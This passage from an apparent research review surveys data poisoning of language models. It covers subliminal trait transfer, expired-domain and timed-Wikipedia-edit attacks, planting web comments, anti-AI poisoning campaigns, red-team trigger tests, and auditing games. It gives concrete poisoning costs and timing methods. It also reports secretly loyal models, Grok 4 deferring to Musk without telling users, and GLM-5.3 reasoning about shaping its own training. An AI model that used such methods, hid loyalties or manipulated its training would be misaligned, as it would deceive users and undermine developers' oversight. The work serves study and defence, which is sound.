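The number method has several disadvantages as a deliberate attack. The attacker needs a teacher that closely matches the student, which is possible when the victim fine-tunes a well-known open model but difficult when the victim is a company that keeps its weights secret. In the number experiments, the biased teacher wrote the student's entire fine-tuning dataset, whereas the attacks on fine-tuning data described earlier needed only a small share of it. Mixing in ordinary data probably weakens the effect quickly. Tang and colleagues found that one number drawn from the biased teacher's distribution transferred less of the bias when nine ordinary numbers followed it than when it stood alone.

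The payloads are also crude. A liking for owls, or for the letter C, is much less precise than a command that has to be exactly right. Cloud and colleagues transferred broader misbehaviour through a misaligned teacher's step-by-step reasoning, and Amjith and colleagues cite work in which backdoors passed to student models. But an attacker who can supply a whole dataset usually has easier and more precise options.

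Readable text is more useful to attackers than numbers are. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing favourable views of Stalin, Ronald Reagan and New York City between model families through normal-looking prose, and the selection method needs no invented text. Both methods remove the main practical obstacle, the need for a teacher model that matches the student.

Developers are more likely to pass on a trait by accident than to face a deliberate attack. A company that trains a copy of a model on data the model wrote meets the theorem's main condition, and the teacher may have written all of that data. Suppose the teacher has picked up a bias from poisoned web pages or faulty reinforcement learning. The company notices, deletes every answer that shows the bias, and trains the next version on the rest. The number experiments give good reason to expect that the next version could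 still pick up some of the bias. Starting the student from a different model should reduce the risk considerably, though it would help less if the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

It is unknown how much of a bias would survive in practice. The main experiments used short fine-tuning runs on data from one biased teacher, and the most detailed comparison between models used students with 160 million weights. A more informative test would give one of several teachers a harmless preference, mix its filtered answers into a normal post-training dataset, and measure the probabilities that the finished assistant assigns to that preference and similar ones.

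## Observations of the open web and deployed chatbots

Unlike the researchers in the pretraining experiments, a real attacker outside the company has to publish the poisoned text online, where crawlers may not collect it and filters may remove it. Outsiders also can't inspect the training data of most commercial models to see whether poisoned text was included. The evidence therefore comes from estimates for public datasets, from people who openly try to poison models, and from what chatbots tell their users.

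### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out how an attacker could change widely used datasets.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures separately. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset they studied, logged the requests and returned only error messages. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. On their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures made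 a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

Their other attack is more relevant to language models. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopaedia, which at the time came out twice a month. A bad edit made just before the snapshot stays in it permanently, even if an editor removes it minutes later. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit succeeds if it is neither too late for the snapshot nor so early that an editor removes it first. The share of articles that an attacker could poison is therefore

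$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\Pr(\text{edit } i \text{ is in time})\times\Pr(\text{edit } i \text{ is still there}),$$

where $D$ is the set of articles. With the best timing this came to 6.5% for English, and the median for other languages was 8.2%. These are calculations from past edits, since the researchers made none of their own. They expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

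After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets published a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The most popular download tool added an option to check it. The check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three datasets released after the warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so that it could include editors' corrections.

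They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset, they found a single domain that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, but its new owner was using it to show advertisements. They found no such domains in LAION-400M. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had used this attack on the two image datasets, but it is only weak evidence about text datasets.

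### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker doesn't need to own a web page to add text to it if the page accepts comments. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues estimated how often such comments would end up in a training dataset. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies the chances of getting through each stage:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page takes comments})\times P(\text{text extracted})\times P(\text{passes filters}).$$

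Researchers searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. Where they found one, they replaced real comments in their own copy of the page with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters that the Allen Institute for AI had used for Olmo 3.

| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% |
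| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

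A careful attacker could need far fewer attempts, because the 0.13% includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comments, which an attacker could skip. Once a comment is on a page, it has about a 4% chance of reaching the dataset, so 250 inclusions would take roughly 6,300 comments. But comments are short. The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 of these comments would contain only about 12,500. Matching the number of tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore more than 200,000 posted ones. Nobody has tested whether such short texts can plant a backdoor, so the number of comments needed could be at either end of this range.

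The filters removed most pages, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with altered comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds to help them get through, but this did not significantly raise the pass rate, probably because the filters score whole pages and one comment has little effect on a page's score.

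A similar attack through advertisements failed. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots in the crawled pages but no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Even when they ran that code on 10,000 pages, they found no text written by an advertiser. Text that human readers can see on a page therefore does not always end up in a dataset.

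The comment estimate has some weaknesses. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, where the default settings of WordPress, the most common platform, let programs post without an account. Real sites may have moderators and protection against bots. In a separate count, less than a quarter of the pages with comments had forms that anyone could use without an account. The estimate is also based on one developer's filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones or remove comments entirely.

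Graf and colleagues tested the effect of the surviving text by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's chosen company. The table shows the increase, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without these comments.

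| Weights | 0.001% poison, after pretraining | 0.001% poison, after fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after pretraining | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The pretrained models clearly picked up the preference, but clean fine-tuning removed most of it, especially from the largest model. A rise of two or three points, averaged over only three pairs of companies, could be chance. The effect on the largest model disappeared when the comments had no "Q" and "A" labels, the format most like ordinary writing. Zhang's team had found that a similar preference lasted through post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights, so the two experiments differ on how durable it is. Graf's results make it plausible that outsiders can get text into a training dataset,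 but it is less clear that the text would change the finished assistant.

### A fictitious company

Web crawlers collect invented pages in large quantities. *Feeding the Crawlers*, a presentation to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes a website for a fictional company. Its creators filled the site with text and made it easy to crawl. In five months it served a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses, and five bots accounted for more than 75% of the traffic. At one point, a crawler that the presenters attribute to Alibaba's Qwen overwhelmed the server.

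A request from a crawler doesn't show that anyone trained on the page. But if a future model could describe the company accurately without web access, the site's text must have reached its training data in some form.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, a service that produces a practically endless supply of faulty code and text. Website owners can hide links to it in their pages or forward crawlers' requests to it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they see such systems as a threat to humanity. One organiser told *The Register* that the code contains logic errors meant to harm models that train on it. According to Red Hot Cyber, which also relies on *The Register*, five people run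 the project and some of them work for major American AI companies.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 306 threads in the project's Reddit group. Of these, 39.5% contained claims that the method works and 16.3% contained scepticism. The paper concluded that the campaign depends on a few developers, while most participants promote, discuss or question the tool. There is no public count of the websites that use the tool or of how much of its output any AI developer has kept in its training data. There is also no evidence that it has damaged a model.

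Poison Fountain's organisers were encouraged by the finding that a small number of documents can plant a backdoor. But the project aims to cause general damage, which depends much more on the poison's share of the data. Olmo 3's developers drew on 137 billion tokens of GitHub code, so 137 million tokens of faulty code would make up only 0.1% of that pool. A crawler could collect that much from Poison Fountain's endless supply, but the code would also have to get past the filters.

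### The death of Donald Trump

The Reddit group r/poisonai also started in January 2026. Its members post absurd news stories, for example that a video game has sold out until 2030, and pretend to believe them. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* says the group aims to show how readily AI models present false information as fact. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls the group "r/poison", says it had 46,000 followers in August. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because it was "clearly satire".

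The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7. In the story, Trump caught it from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited an invented article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. Tom's Guide took WKNA49 for an official news channel, while *When the Internet Lies to AI* calls it a fake local news website. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

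News reports disagreed about what had happened inside the system. AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" the information. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, blames "poisoned training or input data", which could mean two different problems.

### Separating retrieval from training

A few simple tests can show whether a chatbot has just looked up a falsehood or learned it in training.

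| Test | If the chatbot retrieved the claim | If the model learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with no access to search | The claim disappears | The claim remains |
| Remove the false page | The claim disappears once the search index updates | The claim remains until the model changes |
| Compare dates | The claim can appear within hours of publication | The claim appears only in a model trained after publication |

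A chatbot may search without displaying its sources, so the test without search is more reliable on a downloaded model, or through a developer's interface with search switched off, than on the public website. The wording of the question can also affect the result. Some of the reported rabies answers came from the search "when did trump die of rabies", which assumes the death, and a model may respond to such a question by inventing a date.

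A model that repeats a planted claim with no access to search might still be guessing. To rule this out, an investigator could prepare pairs of equally believable false claims, publish one of each pair and keep the other secret. If $A$ is the share of answers that repeat a claim, the effect of publication is

$$\big(A_{\text{after}}^{\text{published}}-A_{\text{before}}^{\text{published}}\big)-\big(A_{\text{after}}^{\text{secret}}-A_{\text{before}}^{\text{secret}}\big),$$

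where "before" and "after" refer to models trained before and after publication. The first bracket shows how much more often the newer model repeats the published claims. The second removes any change that comes from the newer model simply being more gullible or more talkative.

In the DuckDuckGo case, nobody seems to have published a test without search, but the other evidence points strongly to retrieval. The answer cited the false page. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported the answer on June 25, 18 days after the supposed death. He also lists the models behind DuckDuckGo's AI tools, which come from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, has had public weights since August 2025, so it can't have learned about an event in June 2026. For training to be the cause, one of the other companies would have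 had to collect the story, train a model on it and release that model to DuckDuckGo in less than three weeks. The quick correction is also consistent with retrieval, although a company can block an answer without finding its cause.

A test by the BBC journalist Thomas Germain has caused the same confusion. He published a web page about his invented talent for eating hot dogs, and within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. Schneier (2026) discusses the test in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a title that suggests training, but no developer collects a page, trains a large model on it and releases the model in a day. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain describes more worrying examples, including a medical product whose reviews drew on a company's fake study.

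Retrieval attacks can take very little effort. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit could fairly consistently make AI agents produce spam or scams. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested three AI research systems on questions for which somebody had planted a false dataset. The systems retrieved the dataset in 84% of runs and reached the false conclusion without any caveat in about 50%, which is about 59% of the runs in which they found it. Much of their apparent resistance came from never finding the dataset. The paper's subtitle uses the phrase "indirect data poisoning", but neither attack changed a model's weights.

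### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. The French government agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to a company in Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a research organisation, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were so badly designed for human readers that the researchers suspected the network was publishing for web crawlers and AI models, a practice they called "LLM grooming". This is an inference from the sites' design and output, since the operators haven't explained their purpose.

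In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of 450 answers, and 56 answers linked directly to the network's articles. These links suggest that the chatbots retrieved articles while answering, but the test can't show whether the articles had also changed the models, because it measured only what the chatbots told users.

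Some of the articles may well be in training datasets. If 3.6 million articles survived filtering at the same rate as Olmo 3's web pages, roughly one in 80, about 45,000 would remain. The real number could be much lower, because many of the articles are copies or translations, which developers try to remove. The articles also cover many subjects, so the number supporting any one claim would be far smaller.

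In August 2025, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that there is little evidence of successful grooming. They argued that chatbots instead repeat the network's claims because of "data voids", subjects that reliable outlets have written little about. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the source was unreliable. These references tended to appear when a question was so specific that it had little reliable coverage.

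The gap between 33% and 5% is probably due largely to the questions asked. NewsGuard tested chatbots on false claims that the network had already spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda. Its figure is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary users see, but it shows how chatbots respond to questions about these specific stories.

Experiments on retrieval support the idea of data voids. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, the system sometimes missed the planted dataset because a search returned so many other results. Germain's page had no such competition because hardly anyone else had written about him and hot dogs.

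A data void can also be part of an attack. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, found that four chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in about 18% of answers to questions on the war in Ukraine. The institute argued that Russian propaganda deliberately exploits subjects with few reliable sources. On this view, the method works because little else has been published on these subjects, and the network publishes so much that it is likely to have a page relevant to an obscure question. More coverage from reliable sources would help keep chatbots from retrieving the propaganda, whether or not the network exploits these gaps deliberately. It would probably help less if the claims were already in a model's weights.

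### What has been documented

Chatbots have repeated false claims that people planted on the web, sometimes within a day. Crawlers have collected invented pages on a huge scale. Graf and colleagues have plausibly estimated how often planted comments would pass one developer's filters. But none of the campaigns has a confirmed effect on the weights of a production model. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023, and Semgrep found no public evidence in 2026 that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

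How reassuring this is depends on the kind of attack. Suppose that people would have discovered and reported a successful attack with probability $d$. If no report appears, the odds that the attack happened fall to

$$(1-d)\times\text{the previous odds}.$$

The members of r/poisonai want attention and would publicise a model that said Trump had died without searching the web. If the chance $d$ that such a success would be reported is 90%, the lack of any report cuts the odds that one has happened to a tenth. An attacker with a secret backdoor would stay silent, and users would be unlikely to stumble on the trigger. If $d$ is 5% for a backdoor, the lack of reports hardly changes the odds. These values of $d$ are only illustrations, but a success by r/poisonai is more likely to be reported than a secret backdoor.

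Developers can search their own training data, so they could find out more than anyone else, but they have commercial reasons not to publish what they find. A developer who found planted text would still have to show that it had changed the model, and might quietly delete it instead. An outsider who noticed a strange answer would have trouble tracing it to particular documents. The public record would therefore look much the same with or without a carefully planted backdoor in a major model.

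## How red teams test a training pipeline with planted data

A developer can plant harmless poison in its own training data and trace its effects on the finished model. Zhang's team proposed such tests in 2024, and the developers of a few open models have since planted such data. Apertus, a pair of Swiss language models with 8 and 70 billion weights, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues report in *Apertus* (2025) that they added 50 conversations containing a trigger to the pretraining data, each of them twice.

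### Attacker and payload

The team first chooses an attacker to imitate, which determines where the poison enters. To imitate someone who posts on the web, the team adds text to raw web pages before any filtering. To imitate a contractor, it adds examples to a delivery of fine-tuning data. Adding poison directly to the final mixture, as in the pretraining experiments, skips the filters.

In the Apertus conversations, a user asks a question in English and adds a certain string of characters, and the assistant replies in German. This is nearly the same as the "blimrod" example. The developers wanted harmless behaviour that later training could easily overwrite. They also planted false facts about Pokémon, each in 50 documents written as fan-site posts, conversations and dense paragraphs.

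A German reply is also easy to measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* used gibberish for a similar reason. Researchers can detect gibberish during pretraining, but they often have to fine-tune a model before they can tell whether it obeys harmful requests.

If recognising the payload requires judgement, the team also has to test the judge. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Another language model judged whether each conversation showed this behaviour. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, which can make a clean model look slightly poisoned.

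Results for a simple payload may not apply to a complicated one. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 examples to plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger, but their models learned a conditional loyalty much more slowly.

### Budget and controls

Before training, the team should set the amount of poison and record it as a number of documents, a number of tokens and a share of the data. The 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus included 100 copies of its trigger conversations. If each copy was 300 tokens long, they made up 0.0000002% of the data, a far smaller share than in any of the earlier experiments.

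*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French-English models, shows why all three numbers matter. The developers planted 25,600 samples with a trigger for French and another 25,600 with a trigger for German. For the largest model, the paper lists the trigger's share of all tokens as $5\times10^{-5}$ under a heading that says "%". As a percentage, this is a million of the model's 2 trillion training tokens, or about 20 per sample, which might cover the trigger but not the text around it. If the figure is actually a fraction, the total is 100 million tokens, or about 2,000 per sample.

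The best control is a second model trained in the same way without the poison. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had a measurable effect after post-training compared with such unpoisoned models. Lamerton and Roger's results show why a control is needed. When their audit prompts described both the politician and the condition, their smallest trained model showed the loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but the untrained version produced loyal-looking answers in 70%.

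A clean twin of a very large model is expensive. Training the larger Apertus model took an estimated $6.7\times10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and a twin would have taken as many again. A team can save money by training the twin at a smaller size, or by putting the control inside a single model. For example, it could invent 20 similar trigger strings, plant ten of them at random and keep the other ten out of the data. If the poison had no effect, the chance that all ten planted strings would produce more German than all ten unplanted ones would be

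$$1\Big/\binom{20}{10}=\frac{1}{184{,}756}.$$

Testing strings that were never planted would be especially useful for Apertus, because a model trained on more than 1,800 languages might sometimes switch languages when a question ends with a strange string, even without poisoning.

### Filters and survivors

The team then runs the planted documents through the same filters as the rest of the data and counts how many remain after each step. Only this count can show how much of what an attacker publishes ends up in the data the model trains on. Graf and colleagues estimated that amount for web comments, most of which never reached the dataset.

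The poison in the Apertus test probably never went through the web filters, because the developers list it as a separate source in the final mixture. An attacker who posted each conversation twice might also have lost the second copies when the developers removed duplicates.

Even documents that reach the final mixture may not be used in training. The sources for the first stage of Apertus's training total about 8.6 trillion tokens, but the larger model trained on only 5 trillion before the mixture changed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that the models did not necessarily use all the data in each stage. If training drew evenly from every source, about 42% of the first-stage documents went unused. A team can find out how many planted documents the model actually trained on by logging them during training.

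Filters can also increase the share of poisoned data. The *Gaperon* developers hid 35 exam questions with answers among 99,965 web documents, then ranked the whole collection with four quality filters. One filter, which Olmo 2's developers had used, placed all 25 general-knowledge and school-mathematics questions in the top 5%. Keeping only that 5% would raise those questions' share of the data from 0.025% to 0.5%.

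This filter probably favoured exam questions because it had learned to prefer text resembling model-written instructions and popular Reddit explanations. A poisoned document written as a clear question and answer might get the same advantage, but the *Gaperon* developers tested only exam questions. Their own filter, trained to judge general quality, did not noticeably favour them.

### Measuring after every stage

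The team repeats its measurement after each training stage because a test straight after pretraining can miss a backdoor. In one run of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with the rare trigger, the success rate over 32 tries was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference training and 20.0% after reinforcement learning.

Apertus suits this kind of measurement. The larger model's data contained poison only in the first two of five stages, so its last 6 trillion pretraining tokens were free of it. The smaller model skipped the second stage and then trained on about 8 trillion tokens without poison. Neither model's post-training data contained poison. The developers also published intermediate versions of the models, so anyone can test for the trigger before and after the poison stops. However, the two models had different schedules, so a difference in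 their results would not necessarily be due to size.

There seems to be no published result for the German trigger. The evaluation chapter of *Apertus* has sections on memorisation and safety but none on poisoning. The planted text is public, in a dataset that swiss-ai, the project's Hugging Face account, last updated in October 2025. In July 2026 the developers released Apertus 1.5, which continues the pretraining of the first version. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, the smaller model trained on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The model's download page, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, said a technical report would follow within weeks. Comparing the two versions would show whether any trace of the trigger survived the extra training.

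The trigger will most likely not work. In the experiments on document counts, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant even a trigger for gibberish, and in the agent experiments imitation chats were much less effective than prose. Hernández-Cano and colleagues chose a very small amount of planted data to limit side effects and to explore an unstudied scale. A failure would therefore be weak evidence about an attacker who used 250 documents, or who wrote prose instead of imitation chats.

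*Gaperon* reports results from a test in which its developers added a trigger to 1,000 documents from a newer web collection and checked whether the models continued in the intended language.

| Model size | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These models trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, roughly 8 to 15 times as many as the largest model in the count experiments, and each poisoned sample appeared only once in training. Backdoors therefore remain possible at that scale. But 25,600 samples is about a hundred times the 250 that had been enough for gibberish, so the result doesn't show whether 250 would still work. The paper doesn't report how often the models switch to French without the trigger, but this is a small problem because an English document rarely continues in French by chance.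 A larger problem is that the results don't separate the pretrained models from the fine-tuned versions.

### Removing or disclosing the test data

If the team runs the test on a copy of the model that nobody else will use, it can delete the copy afterward. Otherwise it would have to retrain from a version saved before training on the poisoned data began, or train against the payload and accept that some of it might remain.

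Developers of a public model can instead disclose the planted data. *Gaperon*'s developers released their poisoned models so that others could test detection methods on them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discloses 60,000 planted documents, or 0.01% of its training mixture, some with trigger prefixes and others about fictional science. The paper does not pursue the experiments involving these documents, but its researchers published a full list of the planted conditions because the documents remain in the released data. Without that list, another developer could train on the mixture and later mistake the test for a real attack.

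Disclosing a trigger lets anyone use it, which is another reason to choose a harmless payload. Crawlers may also collect the published poison, and later models trained on it would no longer be clean controls. A team could avoid this by keeping some triggers secret until it has finished measuring.

### No payload in 300 prompts

Suppose that a team asks its finished model 300 questions containing the trigger and never gets an answer in German. If the true rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For $n$ questions it is

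$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Independent trials with no payload | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 4,300 | 0.07% |

A backdoor that fails in all 300 tests could still work about 1% of the time. At that rate, an agent that met the trigger 1,000 times would produce the payload about ten times, which could still matter. In the agent experiments, the weakest apparent backdoor worked about seven times in 10,000. A test with 300 questions would miss a backdoor that weak 81% of the time.

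The answers also have to be independent. Lamerton and Roger tested each audit method on each model with ten prompts, sampling three answers per prompt. If answers to the same prompt are correlated by $\rho$, and each prompt has $m$ answers, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Thirty answers therefore count as between 10 and 30 trials, and if none of them is a hit, the upper bound on the hit rate is between 26% (for 10 trials) and 9.5% (for 30). Lamerton and Roger published confidence intervals for other measurements. In one test with 100 conversations about the wrong politician, their medium-sized model never showed the loyal behaviour, and they put the upper limit at 3.7%. This is slightly higher than the 3.0% in the table because they used a two-sided interval and a different approximation.

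The bound applies only to the trigger, model and kind of question that the team tested, so three hundred failures with "blimrod" provide no bound for another word.

To judge the attack in general, the team has to count training runs as well as questions. If the attack fails in all three runs with different random starting points, it could still succeed in up to 63% of runs. Asking the same three models more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

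A team with access to the model's probabilities can get more from each question. For a question $x$, a trigger $t$, an unplanted string $u$ and a fixed German reply $y$, it can calculate

$$\log\pi(y\mid x,t)-\log\pi(y\mid x,u).$$

If this is consistently positive across many questions and unplanted strings, the model has probably learned something from the poison, even if it never writes German in 300 answers. In the subliminal-learning experiments, the probability of "cat" rose long before the word began to appear in sampled answers.

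### What official guidance requires

Several official and industry documents recommend precautions against poisoning, but they leave the details of a test to the developer. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is part of a widely used list of security risks for language-model applications. It recommends ten measures, including tracking where data comes from, vetting suppliers, keeping versions of datasets and running red-team campaigns. Keeping versions would also help a team remove its planted data after a test.

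Some of OWASP's other advice is less useful. It recommends monitoring the training loss for signs of poisoning, but 250 poisoned documents would hardly change the average loss. In the largest model of the count experiments, they made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If the loss on each poisoned token were ten units higher than on an ordinary one, the average would rise by 0.000016. OWASP also gives federated learning as an example of an adversarial technique for testing a model, but it is a way to train a model on data that stays with its owners. It can make poisoning harder to spot because the developer never sees the examples.

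Three other documents address similar topics. AI 100-2, which the American standards institute NIST updated in 2025, defines types of attack and reviews defences. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques, has an entry for poisoning training data. Joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies in May 2025 recommends tracking the origin of data and using hashes and digital signatures to detect changes. None of them is a law or specifies how many poisoned examples a model must withstand.

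Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to take appropriate measures against attempts to manipulate training data or pretrained components. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The article doesn't cover every language model or set a test procedure. It doesn't specifically require a planted-data test, but one could help a provider show that its measures work.

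### Models that write or select training data

A developer that uses models to write, rewrite or filter its training data also has to consider that those models might tamper with the data. A model might do this because someone has poisoned it or told it to, or because it has developed goals of its own. The evidence is stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow form of secret loyalty into open models, which then favoured a politician in conversations. They did not tamper with anyone's training data.

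The paper also points to a deployed model, which its summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, identifies as Grok 4. In July 2025, Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about who made it. This shows that a public model can defer to one person without disclosure to users, but it isn't evidence that anyone poisoned the model.

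The summary also cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. Many developers use similar models to screen training data. A backdoored filter might approve any document that contained the trigger but otherwise appear to work normally. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests that defenders may need monitoring models from an independent source. It also advises developers not to automatically trust anyone with access to the training pipeline, including executives.

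Models may also influence their own training without touching a dataset, because in reinforcement learning they train on their own answers. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. They work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and noticed this while reading transcripts of routine tests.

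Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and it occurred in tasks that didn't mention training or future models. In the examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to get high scores in reinforcement learning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended. They didn't observe a model preserving bad goals this way or altering data meant for a successor.

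The most serious scenarios are still projections. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes one in which AI systems do nearly all AI research and an insider introduces a secret password into their code or instructions. Copies of the model that see the password pass it on to others, and together they tamper with development so that later models are secretly loyal. This would require a backdoor that worked reliably in very capable models, and systems with enough access to change their successors' training unnoticed. The experiments with planted data show that backdoors are possible and can survive later training, which partly supports the first condition, but they don't estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

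Developers can still test models that have this kind of access. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. They also test whether the model can tell an evaluation from real use, because a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

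A data-filtering job would be easier to score than open-ended research. The team could give the model documents of known quality, half of them favourable to its developer or to a chosen politician and half about similar but unrelated subjects. If $K$ is the share of documents that the model keeps, the measure of favouritism is

$$\big(K_{\text{favoured}}-K_{\text{other}}\big)_{\text{model}}-\big(K_{\text{favoured}}-K_{\text{other}}\big)_{\text{independent filter}}.$$

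The second bracket corrects for real differences in quality between the two groups if the independent filter doesn't share the bias. That condition may be hard to meet if both filters learned from the same teacher or the same web pages. A result near zero would apply only to the subjects tested, so a model that favoured a different politician would pass.

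## Blind tests of whether auditors find planted behaviour

Blind tests measure how well auditors find planted behaviour when they don't know the trigger or the payload. In these tests, which researchers call auditing games, one team trains a model with a hidden behaviour and another looks for it. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the second team's report, which nobody could do for an ordinary commercial model.

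A good blind test includes clean models as well as models with a hidden behaviour. Otherwise, auditors who always report a problem are never wrong. Hints also affect how much a success means. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tests two automated auditors on models with planted preferences. The auditors know they are looking for a preference, but they succeed only if they name the right one (owls, for example).

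### A hidden motive

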